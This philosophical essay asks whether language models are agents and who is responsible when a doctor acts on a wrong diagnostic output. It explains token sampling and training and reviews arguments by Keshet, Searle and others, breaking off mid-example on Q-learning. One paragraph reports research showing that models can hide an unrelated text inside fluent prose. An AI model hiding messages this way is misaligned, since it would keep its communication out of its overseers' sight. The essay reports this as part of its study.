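# Whether language models have agency, and who is responsible when people act on their outputs

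## What do language models do, and what do agency and responsibility mean?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far, and it can produce an answer, a summary or a medical opinion by repeating that step. People now act on such outputs in hospitals, courts and offices, which has revived the old philosophical questions of what it takes to be an agent and who is responsible when an action does harm. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers use "agent", "autonomy" and "responsibility" in different senses, and some of their disagreement comes from switching between these senses.

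In an invented case, a man comes to a hospital with chest pain and shortness of breath two weeks after a knee operation. His doctor enters his symptoms, history and test results into a diagnostic assistant, which returns pneumonia as the most likely diagnosis. She accepts it, prescribes antibiotics and sends him home. He actually has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, for which recent surgery is a well-known risk factor. He survives with lasting heart damage. The hospital bought the assistant from a vendor, which built it on another company's language model by adding instructions, a medical database and a screen for doctors to type into. The company that built the model is the developer. The vendor and the hospital are both deployers, meaning parties that offer the model for a purpose, and the doctor is the user, meaning the person who acts on its output.

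### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) uses as its standard example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each step, the model passes all the text so far, called the context, through a series of calculation blocks (96 in GPT-3). The last block produces a list of numbers that depends on the whole context. The model also has a learned list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To score each token, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry, then adds up the products and a learned constant. Engineers call these scores logits, and they can be positive, negative or zero.

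A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write it in this form, where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a positive number called the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the assistant has produced "The most likely diagnosis is" and only three tokens could come next: "pneumonia" with a score of 2, "pulmonary" with 1 and "asthma" with 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 the scores double before the exponential, so the gaps between them widen.

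| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pneumonia | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| pulmonary | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| asthma | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

(Some columns don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.) A token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable at temperature 1 and about 7.4 times as probable at temperature 0.5. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a token's probability as proportional to its score, but this is imprecise, since "asthma" has a score of zero and still has a probability of nearly 0.1.

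The program still has to pick a token. It can always take the most probable one, which engineers call greedy decoding, or it can sample, drawing one at random according to the probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in their widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, that greedy decoding produces generic, repetitive text and that sampling is more common in large models. With plain sampling, odd tokens are each improbable but so numerous that they come up often enough to spoil sentences. Engineers therefore lower the temperature or exclude the least probable tokens before the draw, for instance by keeping only a set number of the highest-ranked ones.

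The model then adds the chosen token to the context and repeats the computation. If it chooses "pulmonary", "embolism" may well be the most probable next token, and the doctor gets the right diagnosis. With the invented scores, this would happen in about one run in four at temperature 1 and about one in eight at temperature 0.5. Lowering the temperature makes the output more predictable, but it makes the output more accurate only when the right answer has the highest score.

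The figure 0.67 is the probability that a certain token comes next, not the probability that the man has pneumonia. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) summarises an argument by the philosophers Keeling and Street that there is no reliable way to get from the probability of a string of tokens to a degree of confidence in what the string means. The same diagnosis can be worded in many ways, each with its own probability.

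Hydari and Iqbal think it is imprecise to call language models random, as people often do. With the same weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the same context and the same numerical conditions, a model computes the same scores every time. Randomness enters when the next token is drawn, and even that draw normally uses a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure whose output looks random. Someone who controls all of this can reproduce an answer token for token. A hospital that uses a commercial service usually cannot, because the provider may change the model version or group requests together in ways that shift the probabilities slightly. Nor could anyone check every possible output beforehand, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different continuations of only twenty tokens.

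### Pretraining, post-training and agent systems

Training produces the scores, and it has two broad phases. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and at every position compares the model's probabilities with the token that follows. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In the worked example, the error would be 0.41 if the training text continued with "pneumonia" and 2.41 if it continued with "asthma". An algorithm then changes all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this across the whole body of text. Millière and Buckner call the result a base model. It continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, so if it were given the doctor's notes, it might produce more notes.

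Post-training is any change the developer makes to the weights after pretraining. It usually begins by training the model to predict tokens in examples of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model produces outputs, people or another model rate them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated outputs more probable. Barandiaran and Almendros describe one method that rates every step in a chain of reasoning and another that ranks several whole answers to the same question against each other. Reinforcement learning doesn't require existing text for the model to match, because the ratings determine what counts as success. Softmax and sampling work as before, but the token scores that go into softmax now reflect which outputs were rated highly.

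Once training ends, the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again, so nothing the doctor types changes them. The model itself retains nothing from one call to the next, and it can use earlier text only if the surrounding software includes that text in the new call.

An agent system is a language model that engineers have placed in a loop with tools, memory and a task, so that software carries out its outputs without a person acting on each one. Hydari and Iqbal describe how the loop works. The software assembles a context from the goal, the conversation so far, stored notes and a list of available tools, and the model generates an output. The software then interprets that output as an action, such as a database query, executes it, and adds the result to the next context. Barandiaran and Almendros list five kinds of additions that engineers use to turn a model into an agent system: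 extended memory, planning, evaluation of its earlier outputs, tools, and exchanges with other agent systems.

The loop allows a single token to lead to an action before anyone reviews the output. In the original case, nothing happens to the patient until the doctor writes a prescription. If the vendor had connected the assistant to the hospital's pharmacy, sampling "pneumonia" could have triggered an order for antibiotics before anyone read the diagnosis.

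A statement about "language models" may be true of a base model but false of the systems that developers and vendors build from it. The claim that a system learned only to predict the next word of existing text fairly describes pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning. The claim that it carries out tasks unattended is true of some agent systems but not of any model on its own.

### Agency and autonomy

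Minimal agency is the capacity to interact with one's surroundings and adjust one's behaviour towards an end, which does not imply having a mind. Intentional agency also requires acting because of one's own beliefs, desires or intentions, and is closer to what philosophers usually mean by agency. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) follows the philosopher Markus Schlosser in taking the capacity to act intentionally as the standard definition. A moral agent is a being that others can appropriately praise, blame and hold accountable for what it does.

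Some authors' definitions do not fit neatly under one of these headings. In their book on organised groups, Christian List and Philip Pettit say that an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to intervene when the two do not match. Their example is a simple robot. Whether it has intentional agency or only the minimal kind depends on whether such states count as beliefs and desires. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, applies this definition to AI and contrasts it with a view drawn from the philosopher Charles Taylor, on which an agent actively makes decisions in accordance with its own desires. On that view, a robot that merely closes the gap between two readings would not be an agent.

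A thermostat, a dog, a company and an adult human being show how much the three kinds of agency can differ. A thermostat has minimal agency because it senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off to keep a room at 20 degrees. It would not count as an agent for Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who in 2004 listed the ability to learn among the essential features of an artificial agent. Hardly anyone thinks a thermostat wants the room to be warm, and people who get angry at one don't expect it to answer for its behaviour.

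A dog that scratches at the door plausibly does so because it wants to go out and expects somebody to open it. This is intentional agency, at least according to philosophers who think animals without language can have beliefs and desires. Scolding the dog for digging up the garden may change what it does next. But its owner does not expect it to understand that the garden was hers or to justify what it did, so the dog is not a moral agent.

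The company is harder to classify. It signs contracts, pursues targets and changes course when sales fall, and its policies may not match any director's opinions. With such groups in mind, List and Pettit set three conditions for holding an agent responsible: it faces a choice in which something good or bad, right or wrong, is at stake; it has the understanding and evidence to judge the options; and it has the control needed to choose between them. If a company can meet these conditions, it is a moral agent even without feelings. Those who disagree reply that only the people in the company have beliefs and intentions and deserve blame. An adult human ordinarily has all three kinds of agency, so everyday speech seldom needs to separate them. How to classify language models is disputed. Keshet (2026), for example, argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that systems which map inputs to probabilities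 cannot be the kind of agent that bears responsibility.

"Autonomy" has two senses, and something can be autonomous in one without being autonomous in the other. Engineers mean operational autonomy, working without step-by-step human direction. Philosophers mean self-governance, setting one's own ends or at least endorsing them on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) warns against confusing the two: a person is autonomous in the philosophical sense when she acts on thoughts and motives that are authentically her own and can control her behaviour, whereas a robot is autonomous in the computer science sense if it can perform complex tasks for long periods with no human in the loop.

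A thermostat that runs all winter without anyone touching it has a great deal of operational autonomy within its one narrow task, but it has no self-governance, because somebody else chose the temperature. A trainee doctor whose supervisor must approve every prescription has little operational autonomy, but she still decides for herself whether to be a doctor and what sort of doctor to be. A dog decides where to run, but as far as anyone can tell, it never asks whether it ought to want what it wants. Whether a company governs itself depends, as before, on whether the ends its board adopts are the company's or only the board's. A vendor's report that its agent system worked for ten hours unattended is evidence of operational autonomy, but it doesn't show whether the system has any ends of its own.

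### Responsibility and its conditions

Nobody in the invented case meant to harm the patient, but the word "responsible" still applies to the people and things in it, in at least four senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these senses as intertwined, and writers on the subject have tried to separate them since the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart did so in the 1960s.

Anything that helped cause the harm is causally responsible for it. Causal responsibility does not imply blame or require agency, so a storm can be causally responsible for a flood. The clot, the operation that led to it, the token "pneumonia" and the doctor's decision to send the man home all helped cause the harm. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, whether or not anything goes wrong. The doctor must examine her patient and reach a diagnosis, and the hospital must be careful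 about the equipment it buys.

According to the encyclopedia, people are morally responsible when their voluntary actions have morally significant outcomes that make it appropriate to praise or blame them. Legal responsibility, or liability, is what a court or statute imposes, such as a duty to pay compensation or a criminal penalty.

These can fall on different parties. The surgeon who operated on the man's knee contributed to what happened, but if he operated well and took the usual precautions against clots, he breached no duty and deserves no blame. If the doctor was negligent, the hospital that employs her may have to pay compensation in many legal systems, even if its managers were not at fault. A colleague who glanced at the screen, suspected a clot and said nothing may deserve moral blame even if he is not legally liable.

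Two conditions for moral responsibility matter most in arguments about computers. One is the control condition, which requires that a person had enough control over what happened. It makes no sense to blame someone for an accident she could not have prevented by acting differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists freedom to choose as a further condition, but many philosophers treat it as part of control, because a person acting under coercion lacks the relevant kind of control over what she does. The doctor had no influence over how the assistant arrived at its answer, but she could have ordered a scan before sending the man home, and nobody forced her to accept the diagnosis.

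The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen. The doctor did not know that the diagnosis was wrong, so the main question is whether she should have known. The answer depends on what a careful doctor would have noticed. She had the record of the knee operation in front of her, but not the scores, and the screen did not show that a rival answer had come up in the computation.

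What someone should have known also changes with time. The encyclopedia describes a programmer in the early days of the internet who released an experimental worm, a piece of code that copies itself. It multiplied far faster than he had expected. Few people then had any experience of worms, and the computer ethicist Batya Friedman asked whether he had really been negligent. Inexperience with worms would not be a convincing excuse today.

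A moral agent can fail to meet these conditions in a particular case, because moral agency is a lasting feature of a being, while control and knowledge vary. If a laboratory had sent the doctor another patient's results under this man's name, with no sign of the mistake, she would still be a moral agent, but she would have an excuse for this diagnosis alone. Some philosophers think a responsibility gap arises when several people contribute to a harm and each has such an excuse.

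## Does being a statistical system rule out agency?

Critics of language models often base their arguments on how the models work. The best-known example is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the title compares a model to a bird that repeats words without knowing what they mean. The comparison is loose, because models do produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, but Millière and Buckner note that the paper is mainly about meaning rather than copying. Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, has since made a fuller argument that starts from token prediction and ends with moral responsibility.

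### From token prediction to responsibility

Keshet's argument has five steps:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and must be able to treat its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is what free will amounts to, as far as responsibility is concerned.
4. Language models have no intrinsic intentionality and cannot treat their actions as their own, so they lack free will in this sense.
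5. It is therefore inappropriate to hold language models morally responsible.

Keshet explains commitment by contrasting a lie with a seizure. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend has taken a course of action that she can defend or take back, so the friend can reasonably blame her. If she instead hurt the friend during an epileptic seizure, she would not have taken any course of action, and blame would normally make no sense.

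"Intentionality" here means being about something, not having a purpose. A thought has intrinsic intentionality if it is about something for the person who has it, without anyone else interpreting it. A sign has derived intentionality if it is about something only because people read it that way. A woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if the yard is empty. According to Keshet, a thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is malfunctioning rather than mistaken, because the number means nothing to the thermometer. On this view, the diagnostic assistant's output "pneumonia" is about the patient's lungs only because the doctor reads it as a diagnosis.

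A person can also own her actions. If she intends to keep a promise but breaks it, she can later recognise that she broke it, and admit this or make excuses. Keshet argues that a model has no single point of view from which it could endorse or disown an output. He argues the same about reasoning models, which learn in post-training to write out intermediate steps before answering. Such a model may generate several explanations and pick the most frequent one, but in his view it does not weigh them as competing reasons.

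The conclusion follows from the premises, but the argument doesn't need the step about free will. If responsibility requires commitment, and commitment requires two things that models lack, intrinsic intentionality and ownership of their actions, then models are not responsible, whatever free will turns out to be. Lacking either one would be enough, which matters because it is much harder to show that models lack intrinsic intentionality than that they do not own their actions.

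The intentionality requirement may also exclude too much. Companies make commitments by signing contracts, yet their plans and policies arguably mean something only because people write and interpret them. If so, either companies are never morally responsible, as some philosophers hold, or commitment does not require intrinsic intentionality. Keshet does not discuss companies, but he could reply that the people in a company have thoughts of their own and can answer for its decisions. People also build and run models, though they don't decide on individual outputs.

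### The Chinese room and the dictionary

Keshet takes much of his case against intrinsic intentionality from two older arguments. The better known is from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which responds to claims about programs that answered questions on short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, even though the story never says so, and some researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

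Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in more symbols, which are in fact questions, and he uses the rules to choose symbols to pass back. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running these rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

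A common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a counterexample by the philosopher David Cole, who imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and that none of them understands English. Cole himself would still understand it. Someone who carries out a process can therefore lack an understanding that the process produces, so the man's failure to understand Chinese does not show that the system fails to understand it. However, the example gives no reason to think that the system understands anything.

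Barandiaran and Almendros doubt that intuitions about Searle's Chinese room carry over to something as large as a language model. They estimate that a person doing GPT-3's arithmetic by hand, at ten seconds per operation and forty hours a week, would need around 500 million years to summarise a 1,750-token essay. This is a good reason to distrust intuitions that come from picturing a man with a rulebook, but it doesn't refute Searle, who can say that shuffling symbols for longer would not teach the man what they mean.

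Searle allows that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think, so he does not limit minds to living things. He explicitly assumes, as an empirical fact, that brain processes produce intentionality. He argues that a program alone could not produce it, which leaves open what else a machine would need.

The other argument is the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Someone learning a language only from a dictionary written in that language would go from one unknown word to another without reaching the things they stand for. A model trained only on text appears to be in the same position. Keshet thinks that adding images and sound helps only a little, because current models still rely too heavily on text and describe things that are not in the picture. That claim is about how well particular systems perform, and it could become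 false even if models still generated tokens the same way.

Millière and Buckner review several accounts of how a model's words could refer to things in the world, and not only to other words. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of names, a person can refer to someone she has never met, even if most of what she believes about him is false, because her use of the name goes back through other speakers to him. The words in a model's training text have such histories, and the model's outputs might inherit them. But Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Other philosophers think that outputs get their meaning from human texts without any such intention. This view is hard to reconcile with models' ability to coin names for new things, such as parts of a picture made from typed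 characters.

Much of this is compatible with Keshet's view, since inherited meaning can be derived meaning. His claim that models have no other kind is less secure. He draws on Searle and Harnad to argue for part of it, but he assumes the decisive part. He writes that there is no evidence a model's states mean anything to it, but he does not say what would count as evidence. He also takes no position on what physically produces intrinsic intentionality. If that question is open, a description of a model's architecture cannot show that the model lacks intrinsic intentionality.

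Leighton makes a related complaint about theories of language in *Do LLMs Speak?*. On the philosopher Paul Grice's account, a speaker means something only if she intends her audience to respond partly because they recognise that intention. Models probably have no such intentions, so requiring these intentions for language use excludes models by definition. But a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a biscuit is communicating, and she is unlikely to have such complicated intentions either.

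### Descriptions without reasons

Keshet says that probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs fully characterise how models operate, and contrasts this with deliberation. The same form of argument would count against agency in people. In the early eighteenth century, the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor walking around inside would see parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a visitor to an enlarged brain would likewise see neurons releasing chemicals and no understanding. The doctor had reasons for prescribing antibiotics, even though a complete description of her neurons would not mention them.

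Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents, but they also reject the argument that a statistical system cannot be one. They say human agency also looks like a collection of "dumb" probabilistic processes when described at the level of neurons or quantum mechanics. What a system can do depends on how such processes are organised. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for a similar mistake, which is to conclude that because developers pretrained models to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all that models do. Natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, but it does not follow that reproducing is all that animals do.

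Describing a language model as a statistical system can leave out how it makes its predictions, as an experiment with the board game Othello shows. Researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on written records of moves. The model was never shown the board's state, yet they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a piece of the other colour on one square, the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. It was still predicting tokens, but it used an internal record of the game to do so. Later work suggests that this record is a collection of local rules that sometimes conflict.

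The objection shows only that token prediction and acting for reasons are compatible. A pocket calculator is also made of parts that have no reasons, and describing it as having reasons explains nothing. Describing the doctor as having reasons explains a great deal, such as why she changed her mind or what she will do if the scan shows a clot. We need experiments on models' goals and planning to find out whether it explains anything comparable about them, because their use of softmax doesn't settle the question.

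### Training on sampled outputs

Part of Keshet's case is the claim that "sampling is not used during training". This is true of pretraining but false of reinforcement learning, which scores outputs sampled from the model. Barandiaran and Almendros report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was trained this way. The mistake matters because Keshet says his argument covers reasoning models.

In the invented hospital case, suppose the developer samples 100 answers from the original probabilities. About 67 are pneumonia, 24 are pulmonary embolism and 9 are asthma. Graders who know the confirmed diagnosis reward the 24 pulmonary embolism answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. If the model had always taken the most probable token, all 100 answers would have been pneumonia, and the graders would have had no correct answer to reward. Sampling therefore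 affects what the model learns, which depends on the patient's actual diagnosis as well as on which words usually follow which.

Keshet also says that models learn without correcting themselves. In Constitutional AI, a method Barandiaran and Almendros describe, developers write a set of principles and prompt the model to criticise and revise its own answers in light of them, then train it to predict the revised versions.

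These facts weaken the inference from the training objective to a lack of meaning. Millière and Buckner describe a family of theories in which an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of guiding behaviour accordingly. Suppose a frog has a nerve cell that responds to flies and occasionally to bees. Responding to a bee is an error because evolution selected the cell for catching flies. Millière has also argued, with Dimitri Coelho Mollo, that post-training can play the role of evolution, since it favours internal states that lead to factually accurate answers. If so, a model could misrepresent the world, and Keshet's contrast between mistakes and malfunctions would be less sharp than the thermometer example suggests, because the frog's mistake is also a malfunction.

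Human raters reward answers that seem right to them, so post-training may instead give a model's internal states the function of tracking what raters like. Even if the theory is correct, it shows only that models have what frogs have, and people don't hold frogs responsible for their actions.

### Objections to the argument

One of the four objections Keshet answers in an appendix concerns the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining what something does by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Chess players do this when they say a program is protecting its queen because it wants to win. According to the objection, a system is an agent if the stance works well enough on it. Keshet answers that the stance is only a tool for prediction and does not show that the system's beliefs mean anything to the system. His answer assumes that having beliefs takes more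 than being predictable in this way, which his opponents deny.

He could instead have asked how well the stance works for models. Millière and Buckner report that a model's answers can change with the wording of a question, so it is hard to say what the model believes. They also describe programs trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. These programs did worse than chance when researchers tested them on negated versions of the same statements. The programs may be at fault, but nobody has yet shown that models have stable beliefs. Such evidence would support the claim that models have intentional agency, but the dog at the door has that too and is not a moral agent.

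Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes, not by what it is made of. On their view, a model with the right organisation would have mental states even though it has no neurons. Keshet accepts that models may have complex internal structures, but replies that equivalent inputs and outputs do not make a system's states meaningful for it. Most functionalists could agree, because they care about what happens between input and output. The philosopher Ned Block made this point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply in a huge table. It could match a person's answers without any of the person's thinking. Keshet does not try to show that models have the wrong internal organisation, which he would have to do to answer functionalists.

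Compatibilists believe that people can act freely even if their actions have causes, as long as the causes are of the right sort, such as a process that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this but says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern what a model does. He again treats two levels of description as mutually exclusive. If adding the knee operation to the notes makes the assistant rank a blood clot higher, it has responded to a good reason for suspecting one, whatever arithmetic produced the change. The more important question is how reliably it would do so. Millière and Buckner collect mixed evidence on this. Models that solve advanced mathematical problems still fail on variants of the old trick question about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers.

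Leighton distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. A model that corrects a false statement when a user challenges it is responding to the norms of conversation, but that doesn't mean it owns them. To own them, it would have to treat what it said as a commitment for which others can hold it accountable. Keshet's reply to compatibilists would be much better if he dropped the claim that models don't respond to reasons and relied on ownership instead.

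The remaining objection is that models produce sophisticated moral arguments, which looks like the work of a moral agent. Keshet replies that a model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking them in another context, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. This is his most convincing reply, though he overstates it. People contradict themselves too, and a model given both passages can usually write something that reconciles them. But that text does not bind the model in its next conversation, which may not include it. When a person says which of two views she holds, others can rely on her answer and reproach her if she abandons it. Better memory might make a model more consistent, but consistency alone may not amount to commitment.

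### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros also deny that models are agents, but they start from embodied theories of mind, which hold that thinking grows out of a living body's interactions with its surroundings. Their argument doesn't rely on commitment or on the claim that programs cannot understand. In their view, an agent does something by itself according to goals or norms, and this requires three things. They give the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar, which has all three.

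| Condition | Bacterium | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: it produces and maintains itself | Its metabolism builds its parts and the membrane around them | People build it, store it and keep it running |
| Normativity: its own survival makes things good or bad for it | Sugar sustains it and poison damages it | Engineers decide what counts as an error or a good answer |
| Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of its dealings with its surroundings | It changes course to reach more sugar | It responds to prompts, though a loop with tools partly changes this |

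The last condition separates someone's actions from events that merely benefit them. When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the patient benefits, but turning over is not the patient's action. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that an agent system comes closer to meeting this condition than a model on its own, because the system's outputs shape what it does next. They still deny that the system is an autonomous agent, because it neither maintains itself nor sets its own norms.

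Some of their supporting claims are too strong. They say that a model is not even directly affected by its own activity, but reinforcement learning changes a model's weights based on its outputs. They also say that models never notice a mistake unless someone prompts them, but they report elsewhere that developers now build self-evaluation into reasoning models. Their central point does not depend on either claim. Even in reinforcement learning, people decide what to reward, and the model does not need rewards to keep existing.

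It is less clear why an agent should have to keep itself alive. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that models can "comfortably" count as agents on a rival theory, which defines minds by how they process representations of the world. Their conclusion therefore depends on the embodied theory behind it. It also helps little in assigning blame. A bacterium meets all three conditions but isn't responsible for anything, so these conditions cannot be what makes people responsible.

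Barandiaran and Almendros call language models a "library-that-talks". People wrote the training texts for purposes such as explaining, persuading or giving instructions, and a model's outputs have the structure of such writing. Post-training keeps the outputs within limits that people find acceptable. The model has no purposes of its own. On this account, the doctor in the hospital case was consulting a great deal of medical writing at once rather than asking a colleague's opinion.

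Comparing a language model to a library explains how advice can be useful without an adviser behind it. The comparison fits a chatbot better than an agent system, which can take actions a library can't, such as ordering antibiotics. Barandiaran and Almendros recognize this difficulty and add that a system that is ready to talk is also ready to give and take commands.

### Randomness, choice and minimal agency

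Keshet is right that sampling is not choosing. In the worked example, a pseudo-random number generator determines whether the doctor reads "pneumonia" or "pulmonary". If the software rolled a die instead, the diagnosis might come out differently, but nobody would have chosen it. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, and it would be odd if that changed whether a system is an agent. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, denying that AI systems are agents partly because they "behave deterministically". For a compatibilist, determinism does not rule out agency.

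Fluent text is not good evidence of choice either. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) shows that language models can write coherent passages in which every word also encodes part of an unrelated text. The encoding might require the model to use the 42nd most probable token, for example, regardless of the passage's topic. A reader could still mistake the result for a sincere opinion. The paper compares this to *La Disparition*, Georges Perec's novel without the letter "e", which makes readers wonder how much of the text Perec meant and how much resulted from avoiding the letter. However, Perec chose his constraint and could have explained why.

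None of this settles whether models have agency in a weaker sense. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) calls generative models agents but denies that they have mental states. It cites the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes AI as agency without intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros object that Floridi's definition is too broad, because it does not distinguish reaching for a bicycle from being blown into it by the wind. But minimal agency excludes the wind, because the wind does not adjust its direction when it misses the bicycle.

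Keshet's argument, if it works, shows that models are not moral agents. He concludes that responsibility stays with designers, deployers and users, but this does not follow, because it is possible that nobody is responsible. The argument also does not rule out minimal agency. Suppose an agent system goes through a hospital's test results every night and orders further tests until it finds a cause for each abnormal one. It would be adjusting its behaviour to reach a goal, even though every step was token prediction, and it would still make no sense to blame it for missing a clot.

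## Do language models and the systems built on them act on goals?

A hospital's agent system might order a scan as a step towards a diagnosis, or because scan orders often follow notes like the patient's in its training text. The order would look the same either way, but if the scanner broke down, a system pursuing a diagnosis would try another test. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) defines agency as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, which covers both cases. Philosophers who want a more exact definition disagree about what else agency requires.

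### Learning and conversation

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, uses one of the least demanding definitions of agency. He argues that AI acts successfully and improves by learning, yet understands nothing. A sea wave also changes things, but it can't learn to change them differently or better. He notes that ChatGPT far outperformed GPT-3 after OpenAI added reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals most directly with agency.

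Floridi's evidence that ChatGPT lacks intelligence includes a riddle it failed in early 2023: what is the name of Laura's mother's only daughter? He acknowledges that such evidence dates quickly because developers fix known mistakes. His claim about agency doesn't depend on this evidence. If learning to act successfully is enough for agency, a system that solves the riddle is still an agent.

The philosopher Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that ChatGPT produces meaningful texts only with a user who writes a suitable prompt, judges the result and asks for corrections. Van Lier concludes that the agent is the user and the model together, with the user in charge, and that this joint agent has plenty of intelligence. The objection fits someone drafting a letter with a chatbot better than it fits an agent system that works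 all night from one instruction. Needing a partner also doesn't rule out being an agent, since a human consultant waits for a question too.

Van Lier also objects that Floridi's concept of an agent is too wide. In their 2004 paper, Floridi and Jeff Sanders first define an agent as a system that initiates a change in its environment, and accept that an earthquake qualifies. She sees no point in calling an earthquake an agent when "cause" would do. However, Floridi's later contrast with the wave relies on learning, and earthquakes can't learn either.

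Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue that agency comes in degrees and varies with the setting, so they reject the search for a single threshold. A self-driving car, for example, may handle a motorway well but fail to recognise what pedestrians in Lisbon expect when an ambulance needs to pass, which might differ from what people expect in San Francisco. They argue that a chatbot in conversation meets three conditions for minimal agency: it is distinguishable from the other participants, regulates its own contributions, and follows norms. One of their examples is Sparrow, a chatbot with 23 built-in rules.

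Symons and Abumusab take their conditions for agency from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. Barandiaran and Almendros, who deny that language models are agents, use much the same conditions but read them more strictly. Symons and Abumusab accept rules that a developer wrote, and they count being a separate participant in a conversation as individuality, even if the system doesn't maintain itself. On this looser reading, a chatbot is an agent in roughly the sense that a thermostat is, but its effects can matter far more because it acts on people and social relationships.

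Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, reply that a threshold is still useful because people treat agents differently from things that merely resemble them. For example, someone whose cat pushes things off tables stops leaving mugs there. In their model, three factors always influence what an agent does: what it has learned and achieved as an individual, what it can do, and its surroundings. Its actions change those factors in turn. An agent must also develop new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack open food with a stone may then try to crack open other objects. They conclude that language models are not yet agents, because people still prescribe what the models should learn and how.

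### Choosing an output for what it leads to

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) develops a more precise test from Fred Dretske's theory of action. An example of action in Dretske's sense could be a bird learning to peck at red pellets because they taste good. Seeing a red pellet puts the bird's visual system into a certain state, and learning connects that state to pecking because the state correlates with red pellets. Butlin points out that AlexNet, an image classifier, meets the same conditions. It has internal patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connects them to the label "panda", yet AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

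He argues that AlexNet lacks sensitivity to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. Engineers trained AlexNet by supervised learning, in which the system receives the right answer for each input and its output has no effect on the next input. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward instead, and its output affects the next input, so it may have to give up an immediate reward to reach a better one.

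One reinforcement learning method, Q-learning, shows how a program can learn to do this. The program keeps an estimate, Q, of the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it calculates an error:

error = R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the program just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The program then adjusts Q(s, a) in the direction of the error.

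Suppose a program loses 1 point for ordering a scan, gains 10 for treating a clot that the scan reveals, and gains 2 for prescribing antibiotics at once, which ends the case. Both estimates in the table start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program moves each estimate by half the error. It orders a scan for three patients with clots.

| After patient | Estimate for ordering the scan | Estimate for treating the clot |
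|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 5.0 |
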